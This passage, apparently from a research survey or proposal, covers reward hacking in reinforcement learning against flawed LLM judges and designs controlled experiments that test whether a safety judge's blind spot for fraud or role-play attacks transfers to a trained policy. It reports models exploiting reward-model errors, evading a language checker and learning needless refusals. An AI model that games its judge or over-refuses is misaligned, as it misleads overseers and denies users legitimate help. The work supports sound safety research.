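In both tasks, the policy first exploited the habits that tended to come with good answers. There were only six runs, but Egashira and colleagues' results with rewarded phrases also suggest this pattern. As answers improve, such habits become more common, and the judge's error then adds to their reward. The policy exploited every habit except blessings in the instruction task and the fixed format in the health task. The researchers suspect that these habits were too rare in those tasks for the policy to find them in time.

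Once a policy had found a habit, the habit spread faster if the model could produce it easily. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed format 66% of the time and the other habits at least 95% of the time. The fixed format was the only exploited habit that spread slowly, and changing the size of the bonus had little effect on how fast it spread.

CHERRL includes runs trained without the bonus, which serve as the full-coverage control. On the health task's own benchmark, the untrained model scored 42.8, the control 47.4, and the policies trained with a bonus between 36.1 and 44.4. On an instruction-following benchmark, the scores in the same order were 31.7, 33.3, and between 23.7 and 27.3. Some general benchmarks showed little of this damage, perhaps because the language models that grade them reward the same habits as the bonus. The control's judge is "unbiased" only in the sense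 that nobody added a bias to it, so the control may have learned to exploit weaknesses that both judges share.

Rewarding an irrelevant habit is different from leaving a criterion out of a rubric. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison closer to the second case, in which reversing a rubric's criteria cut the trained policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while omitting criteria made the policy worse only gradually. Reversing a judge's verdict differs in the same way from leaving an error unchecked.

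### A model that had read about its judge's errors

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a policy trained to exploit some reward-model errors would also exploit others that training had not rewarded. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes with chocolate in them or marking down advice to see a doctor. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 523,000 invented news stories, memos, paper abstracts and other documents that described these errors as real findings.

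Next, they trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first with examples and then with 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The reward increased when the model exploited those errors and did not depend on the remaining five. One of the five held-out errors was a supposed preference for poems followed by extra verses about writing the poem. The table shows how often the model exploited an error when it had the opportunity.

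| Stage | The 47 rewarded errors | The 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the invented documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the examples | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |
| All training except the documents | – | 20% |

The original rates are above zero because some recipes contain chocolate anyway. By the end, the model exploited the held-out errors at least as often as the ones it had been rewarded for. It had apparently learned to do whatever it predicted reward models would favor, and it also picked up new preferences from a news article in the prompt.

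The last row limits how far this result applies to other policies. Without the documents, the same training raised exploitation of the held-out errors by only three points. Writing camelCase code or adding chocolate to recipes gives no indication that a judge also rewards verses about verse-writing. The documents made that connection by presenting all 52 as errors of the same reward models. A policy that learns to exploit one gap in a safety judge has no comparable link to other gaps unless it learns about them some other way, for example from published descriptions of the judge's weaknesses in its training data.

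The size of the effect is also somewhat uncertain. Marks and colleagues found that a few training examples exploited held-out errors by mistake. Exploitation of the held-out errors still rose when they repeated the training without the example stage, so those examples can't be the whole explanation. But the reinforcement learning stage didn't filter out answers that exploited both kinds of error at once, so it could have rewarded some of the held-out behaviour by accident.

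### When a false rejection can remove a category

In the arithmetic experiment, false rejections only delayed learning. In Yue and Vance's quiz, twelve false rejections made a policy lose almost all the capitals of former states that it knew. The results differ because of what the policy could do about a rejection in each experiment.

Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the checker rejected every answer written in English. At first it rejected almost everything. Then the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to insert repeated words that made the language-identification program misclassify its answers. Both models went on to learn the sums. Because the error depended on an answer's wording, the models could avoid it by rewording correct answers.

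A policy can't avoid the error when a judge rejects "Belgrade" as the capital of Yugoslavia, because the error is tied to the question. Egashira and colleagues make the same point about a checker that rejects every answer in some domain, where they expect learning to stall at best. In the quiz, the policy went further and stopped answering questions in that category, because the judge rejected correct answers while "I don't know" earned half a point.

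If a safety judge rejects harmless answers about insurance claims only when they contain the word "fraud", the policy can learn to avoid the word. If the judge rejects every answer on the subject and accepts refusals, the policy will probably learn to refuse questions about insurance claims.

### What the policy does before training

When the planted error is missed harm, the subject of the request is enough to put the policy inside the blind spot. The policy then only has to comply, whereas with "python" it had to produce a particular word by chance. The starting model's compliance rate in the uncovered category is therefore the equivalent of a pattern's initial frequency.

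Suppose a judge fails to penalize harmful answers to fraud requests but still rewards their helpfulness. If the starting model complies with one fraud request in ten, 57% of groups of eight responses will contain at least one harmful answer for the reward to reinforce. If it complies with one in a thousand, only 0.8% of groups will. The judge has the same blind spot in both cases, but groups with a harmful answer to reinforce are about 70 times as common for the first model.

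The blind spot matters only if the policy sometimes complies with fraud requests, but compliance alone isn't enough. Junk answers spread in the maths experiments because correct answers were hard to produce. A refusal is easy, and a working judge accepts it nearly every time, so fraud requests are more like the easy problems on which Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation. If the judge simply accepts harmful answers as it does refusals, both earn the same reward, and even frequent compliance gives the policy nothing to learn from. The blind spot becomes dangerous when something else in the reward favours the harmful answer, or when the judge also rejects some refusals.

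A low starting rate may also rise during training. Training rewards compliance with harmless requests about insurance, because complying is the right response to them. CHERRL's policies were quickest to exploit the habits that came with good answers. Khursheed and colleagues' model gave no harmful answers at first to requests with the grader's note, but it learned to answer nearly all of them.

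## Controls that a harm-category test needs

None of the experiments so far trains a policy against a safety judge that misses one harm category but works on the others. Such a test needs controls beyond comparing this judge with a fully working one, because several other differences between training runs can look like transfer. The protocol below uses insurance fraud as the missing category, then adapts the same controls to a judge that misses a style of attack. It assumes ten harm categories with equal numbers of training requests, a similar number of harmless requests, and the same GRPO settings in every run.

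### Making the hole and checking it

The most reliable way to create a blind spot is with a rule in the training code. The experimenter labels every training request by category in advance, and for fraud requests the code replaces the judge's safety score with the score a safe response would get. Deleting the fraud line from the judge's written instructions is more realistic but less reliable, because the judge's underlying model may still penalize responses that help with fraud.

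Other lines in the instructions can also enforce the deleted line's requirement. In a safety judge, a line against helping with crime would still penalise fraud after the fraud line was deleted. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Rubric Dropout*, where they randomly switched off grading criteria during training. If $r$ criteria express the same requirement and each is off with probability $f$, the requirement disappears only with probability $f^r$. With three copies and $f=0.5$ that is 12.5%, so they also tried switching off similar criteria together. In the judge instructions that Khursheed and colleagues used for their full constitution, a sentence outside the harm rule counts an open refusal of a harmful request as help, so deleting the rule alone would leave some of the reward for refusing.

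The experimenter should sample several answers from the starting model to each of a set of requests from every category, score them with the altered judge, and compute $J$ for each category. $J$ should be near 0 for fraud and unchanged for the other categories. If $J$ is not near 0 for fraud, a policy might stay safe on fraud only because the judge still detects it. Apparent spillover might come from accidental damage to the judge's other verdicts if $J$ has changed elsewhere.

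### A starting model with room to change

If the starting model refuses every fraud request, it will look safe after almost any training, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the reward model's blind spot did no harm. The models Lee and colleagues used are better subjects because both carried out roughly a quarter of HarmBench requests before training.

The experimenter should measure the refusal rate before training in each category, not just overall, because it can vary widely between categories, as it did in Mushtaq and colleagues' experiment. The test should use categories where this rate is between about 20% and 60%. At a 20% refusal rate, 83% of groups of eight answers contain both a refusal and a harmful answer for the judge to rank, compared with only 15% at a 2% rate.

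### Runs without the hole

The full-coverage control measures how much harm remains when the judge has no blind spot, so that the experimenter doesn't attribute that harm to the blind spot. The baseline without reinforcement learning is the starting model, tested on the same requests. If a policy ends at 30% compliance, the experimenter needs this baseline to tell whether training lowered the rate from 40% or raised it from 10%.

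A third comparison uses runs in which the safety score is off in every category and the rest of the reward stays the same. It is needed because rewards for answering harmless requests can loosen refusals on their own, as a control run by Khursheed and colleagues suggested. Suppose fraud compliance rises from 40% to 55% in these runs, while the policy with only the fraud hole stays at 40%. Safety training on the other nine categories then prevented a 15-point rise in fraud compliance, which a comparison with the starting model alone would miss.

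### As many errors somewhere else

A judge with a blind spot makes more mistakes than a working one and also accepts more answers. Either difference could make a policy less safe, whichever harm category the mistakes fall in.

The scrambled control is a reward model that makes as many false accepts as the one with the fraud blind spot but spreads them over all harm categories, as Yue and Vance did with rejected quiz answers. If the policy trained with the control is as unsafe on fraud as the policy trained with the blind spot, concentrating the errors on fraud made no difference.

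A control judge with random errors should make as many wrong verdicts as the judge that ignores fraud, even if this means ignoring harm on more requests. For example, if 100 of 1,000 harmful requests concern fraud, and the starting model complies with 40% of those and 20% of the rest, one answer per request gives 40 harmful fraud answers and 220 harmful answers in total. The judge that ignores fraud would wrongly accept 40 answers, but a judge that ignores harm on a random 10% of all requests would wrongly accept only about 22. It would have to ignore harm on about 18% of requests to reach 40. The experimenter should choose these requests once and keep them fixed, because the judge that ignores fraud also treats a given request the same way every time. Drawing new errors for every answer is a different control. Yue and Vance did this with false rejections, and 17 of the 91 runs ended up refusing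 nearly everything.

The second control matches the holed judge's strictness by loosening the working judge's threshold until both accept the same share of the starting model's answers. The loosened judge misses the mildest harm in every category. If a policy trained with it also complies more with fraud requests, the increase under the holed judge may be due to general leniency rather than its blind spot.

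After training, Yue and Vance also compared each judge's policies with the three random-rejection runs closest in overall abstention. A harm test should match runs on refusal rates from the covered categories only, because the overall rate includes the fraud requests and matching on it would hide some of the effect.

### Which requests the policy trains on

There are four combinations to test, because the judge can have the hole or not, and training can include fraud requests or not. If a rule in the code creates the hole, the two combinations without fraud requests are identical, since both judges give the same rewards, and one set of runs covers both. If the hole comes from editing the judge's instructions, the experimenter should run all four, because any consistent difference between the two combinations without fraud requests would mean that the edit changed verdicts outside fraud.

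Training a control policy without the fraud requests measures how far refusal spreads from the other nine categories. If that policy answers 12% of fraud requests and the policy trained with the hole answers 30%, the wrong verdicts added 18 points. If both answer 30%, the hole did no more damage than a lack of fraud training, and it would be a mistake to say that it taught the policy to answer. Extra requests from the other categories should replace the fraud requests, so that the number of harmful requests stays the same.

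The experimenter should also run the test with and without a helpfulness reward on harmful requests. Otherwise, the effect of rewarding useful fraud advice may be mistaken for the effect of the missing safety score. Each version needs its own full-coverage control. Both versions must also reward answers to harmless requests, or the policy could refuse everything without losing reward and look perfectly safe. Lee and colleagues gave their helpfulness score only to answers to harmless prompts. The score made the Llama policies more useful, raising the rate at which a judge preferred their answers to the starting model's from 23% and 34% to 59% and 53%. But this result doesn't show what a helpfulness reward does on harmful requests that the safety score doesn't cover.

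Test requests that closely resemble training requests would make memorised answers look like transfer. Yue and Vance classed 324 of their 750 PopQA test questions as near-duplicates because they had the same answer as a training question or very similar wording. On this dataset, their measure of how closely refusals followed a strict judge's rejections fell from 0.39 to 0.28 without the near-duplicates. In a fraud test, a request that repeats the scheme from a training request but changes the insurer's name is a near-duplicate.

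Overlapping categories cause the opposite mistake. A phishing email is both fraud and cybercrime. If the judge penalises it as cybercrime, the policy also receives some training against fraud, and the experimenter could mistake its safe behaviour on fraud for evidence that it learned a general idea of harm. The experimenter should label each request with every category that applies and remove requests with more than one label from both training and testing.

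### More categories, and harmless requests

Fraud may be unusually easy or hard to separate from other harm, so the experimenter should repeat the test with the hole in other categories, such as weapons, privacy and self-harm. Mushtaq and colleagues found that removing refusals spread much further from a broad category than from a specialised one, so testing one category isn't enough. Rotating the hole also makes the runs more useful, because a run with the hole in weapons shows how the policy treats fraud when the judge covers it.

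A test that uses insurance fraud as its harm category also needs harmless requests on the same topic, such as how to appeal a rejected claim or how insurers detect false ones. If the policy refuses these too, its low compliance with fraud requests comes from avoiding the subject rather than from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

A general test of over-refusal can miss large changes in how often a policy refuses harmless prompts. The two Llama policies that Lee and colleagues trained against WildGuard each refused 9.6% of the safe prompts in XSTest, compared with 8.0% for the starting model. On OR-Bench-Hard, which also uses harmless prompts that sound harmful, one policy refused 59% and the other 20%, compared with 29% before training.

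### The same test for a style of attack

In the second experiment, the hole consists of harmful requests from every category, written as scenes in which one character asks another for help. The covered region consists of plain requests and requests in other styles. The experimenter makes the scenes by rewriting plain requests, so the boundary of the hole is known exactly.

Rewriting can make a request vaguer, so low compliance might only mean that the rewritten scene no longer contains a dangerous request. To rule this out, the reference judge should see the original request and decide whether the answer would help someone carry it out.

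Half the runs should use different requests for the plain form and the scene. Matched pairs like those in Khursheed and colleagues' training make the boundary unusually easy to learn, so results from matched pairs alone wouldn't show that policies always learn sharp boundaries. Harmless scenes replace the harmless insurance questions, and the scrambled judge spreads its errors over all styles. Testing should include styles that resemble the exempted one to different degrees, such as a film script and a computer program.

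### A reference judge without the same gap

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of the judge that supplies the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, and within each subject their main runs differ only in whether GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B marked each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also marked answers throughout training, but its marks never affected the reward.

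The table gives each judge's false accepts before training, as a share of all criteria. The last column gives the share that all three panel members rejected, out of the criteria that the training judge had started to accept since the previous checkpoint.

| Training judge | Subject | False accepts before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | 39% → 65% |
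| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no trend |

On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as its judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the other policy kept improving. The choice of judge probably caused the difference, although there was only one run with each judge. The comparison doesn't show which of GPT-4o-mini's weaknesses was responsible, because the two judges differ in many ways. Using a rule in the code to create a blind spot for fraud would solve that problem, because the judges would then differ only in that rule.

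The panel could still share a gap with the training judge, because both used the same criteria. In the medical run with the better judge, the panel preferred the trained policy to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the criteria. When it judged without the criteria, it preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The criteria mostly rewarded responses for including things and rarely penalised errors or padding. In a fraud test, a reference judge that received the edited safety instructions would likewise tend to miss fraud, however capable it was.

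The original, unedited judge is also a poor reference, because the full-coverage policy was trained against it and may have learned to exploit its natural weaknesses. If so, that judge would rate the policy as safer than it is, and the experiment would overestimate the damage done by the hole. The reference judge should come from a different developer and have separately written instructions.

A steady error in the reference judge does less damage than one might expect. If it marks a share $a$ of safe answers as harmful and misses a share $b$ of harmful ones, a true compliance rate $h$ appears as

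$$a + (1-a-b)\,h$$

If the judge makes the same errors on all three models, the share of the safety gain obtained without coverage is still correct. The share is a ratio of two differences, so $a$ cancels within each difference and the factor $1-a-b$ cancels between numerator and denominator. The effect in percentage points is still wrong, because a single difference keeps the factor $1-a-b$.

Yang and colleagues applied similar reasoning to rubric training. Every 20 steps, they scored a policy with both its training judge and a stronger one. On medical questions, the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell. A constant bias in either judge can't explain this divergence. But they point out that the stronger judge's errors might change as the policy's style changes.

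A human audit has to address that possibility. Lee and colleagues' audit found that their reference judge greatly overstated how much harm was missed, but it covered only the last steps of two runs. In a harm test, annotators should read answers from the starting model and every kind of run without knowing which model wrote each answer. The sample should include answers inside and outside the hole, and some that the reference judge called safe. Above all, the audit should check whether the judge's error rates differ between policies.

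Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge. They have the policy write answers with the grading criteria in its instructions, then compare how likely it is to write those same answers with and without the criteria. A small difference suggests that the policy has absorbed the criteria. Within each run, this measure had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score. A version for testing harm categories could put the full safety rules, including those on fraud, in the instructions, but nobody has tested whether that works.

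Researchers need to fix the categories before training and report results for each one. If fraud compliance rises from 4% to 40% and the other nine categories don't change, the overall rate rises by only 3.6 points.

### Why testing the judge is not enough

Two theoretical results explain why scoring the judge on a fixed set of answers can't settle whether its blind spots transfer to a trained policy, even though skipping the training would take less compute.

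Lukas, a co-author of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), gives the example of a chatbot that writes harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. Such answers are so rare in the reward model's data that the model can score all of them wrongly and still have a very low average error. A policy that optimises the reward may then produce only answers of this kind.

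Suppose the developer accepts any reward model whose average error on the data is below 1% of the reward range, and answers in the emoji style make up 0.5% of that data. A reward model that gives every emoji-style answer the maximum reward and scores all other answers correctly would be accepted, because its average error is at most 0.5% of the range. A policy that always gives harmful answers in that style would then get the maximum reward. Better data can't rule this out if there are at least 100 harmful styles that don't overlap, because at least one of them must make up 1% or less of any dataset.

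A small enough reward-model error guarantees a good policy when the data include every possible answer. But the error has to shrink along with the frequency of the rarest answer, which makes the guarantee impractical. Penalizing the policy for moving away from the starting model doesn't remove the problem. This is a worst-case result, so it shows that a bad reward model can pass the test, but not how often training produces one.

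The hole deliberately left for fraud isn't rare, so a check by category will find it. The theorem matters more for the region the judge supposedly covers, where the policy may learn to write harmful answers unlike those in the check. So the experimenter should recompute $J$ on each trained policy's own answers.

The second result concerns repairs to a reward. In the standard theory, training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ leads to the policy

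$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the reward. The outcome depends on the starting policy, which a score on fixed answers ignores. Suppose a harmful fraud answer earns 0.2 more than a refusal and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A model that complied with 10% of fraud requests ends at 45%, and one that complied with 0.1% ends at 0.7%. Both trained against the same judge, with the same accuracy.

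Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use this dependence to prove an impossibility result. They consider a reward that favours an irrelevant feature, such as length, and a repair that removes the preference. They construct four cases with the same test data, original reward, repaired reward and true quality scores, and vary only the starting policy. Every possible score on the test data is therefore identical in all four cases, but the results of training differ. The repair succeeds in one case and makes the policy worse in another. In a third, it improves the policy but also changes another unwanted feature, and in the last, it changes such a feature without improving the policy.

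Checking the trained policies is provably sufficient. The experimenter trains one policy on the original reward and another on the repaired reward, then compares their outputs on true quality and on every other unwanted feature. This can rule out side effects only on the features measured.

In one experiment, a length penalty changed more than answer length. The penalty was added to GRPO training of a small Llama model, with four runs per setting. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence also rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%.

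Repairing a safety judge by restoring its coverage of fraud might push harmful answers into another category or style, so the experimenter needs to measure those as well. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing at least two starting models of different origin, which would also suit a harm test. As a first check that needs less compute, they suggest sampling several answers from the starting model and keeping the one the judge scores highest. This can reveal some exploitable errors, but not those in answers the starting model almost never writes.

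### How many runs

Training the same model twice with the same settings can give very different policies. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen twice on Jev's probabilities, with gpt-4o-mini deciding the uncertain cases. One policy carried out 6.0% of HarmBench requests and the other 23.7%, almost the same as the 24.0% before training. A single run could therefore have made the reward look either very effective or useless.

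An exact permutation test allows for this variation. If the hole has no effect, the labels "holed" and "control" are interchangeable. With two runs of each kind, there are six ways to choose which two of the four carry the label "holed". Even if both holed policies are less safe than both controls, that arrangement would occur by chance one time in six. With $n$ runs of each kind, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is

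$$p_{\min} = \frac{1}{\binom{2n}{n}}$$

| Runs of each kind | Ways to assign the labels | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1/6 = 0.167 |
| 3 | 20 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| 4 | 70 | 1/70 = 0.014 |
| 5 | 252 | 1/252 = 0.004 |

Two runs of each kind can never give a significant result, however large the difference. Yue and Vance's matched comparison of the twelve verdicts had three runs of each kind, so its p-value couldn't be lower than 0.05. When they compared faithful and scrambled copies of a judge's verdicts, the p-values were 0.014 for Qwen, with four runs against four, and 0.029 for Llama, with four against three. Both are the smallest p-values possible with that many runs.

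Testing on more requests doesn't make up for too few training runs. Mahmoud and colleagues report confidence intervals over test questions, but as they acknowledge, these don't measure how much the results would change in a second training run.

Planning several comparisons makes the significance threshold stricter. With four comparisons, the usual correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0125, and a test with four runs of each kind can't quite get that low. The comparisons can share a control, so adding runs to the control takes fewer runs than adding them to every holed condition. With six control runs and three holed runs, there are 84 possible assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.012.

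Rotating the hole across categories is even more efficient. With four categories, four policies are trained, each against a reward model with a hole in a different category. If the position of the hole doesn't matter, all 24 ways of matching holes to policies are equally likely. The test adds up each policy's compliance in its own uncovered category. If the true matching gives the highest total, the p-value is 1/24, or 0.042, from only four runs. With five categories, it is 1/120. This tests whether the damage is greatest inside the hole, but measuring the size of the damage still requires the full-coverage control.

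A set of about 50 runs looks affordable for models of this size. Yue and Vance's runs took about three hours each on one modest GPU, though safety runs would probably take longer because the answers are longer than quiz answers. Lee and colleagues paid $1.60 to $2.20 per run for Jev's verdicts, which would come to $80 to $110 for 50 runs.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The final table uses the invented rates given at the start, 40% fraud compliance before training and 4% with full coverage. Three columns show the three rival predictions, that the policy copies the reward model's blind spot, exaggerates it, or stays safe. The policy counts as safe only if it still answers harmless insurance questions. The last column adds the explanation that only the number of errors matters.

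The partial hole, in which the judge misses harm on 60% of fraud requests, tests for exaggeration. Real results may match different columns in different rows. For example, a policy might stay safe with a silent hole but comply once helpful fraud answers earn a reward, which would mean that refusal spreads between categories but a consistent incentive can override it. In the attack-style experiment, the exempted style replaces fraud.

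| Training | Copies | Exaggerates | Stays safe | Only the number of errors matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Full coverage | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| No safety score in any category | 40% or more | 40% or more | 40% or more | 40% or more |
| Silent hole | Near 40% | Near 40%, with a rise in related categories | Near 4% | Slightly above 4%, with a similar rise in every category |
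| Hole with helpfulness reward | Far above 40% | Far above 40%, with a rise in related categories | Near 4% | Slightly above 4%, with a similar rise in every category |
| Partial hole with helpfulness reward | Near 60% | Far above 60% | Near 4% | Slightly above 4%, with a similar rise in every category |
| Fraud requests left out | Near 40% | Near 40% | Near 4% | Near 4% |
| Scrambled hole, or lenient judge | Slightly above 4% | Slightly above 4% | Near 4% | Same as with the fraud hole |
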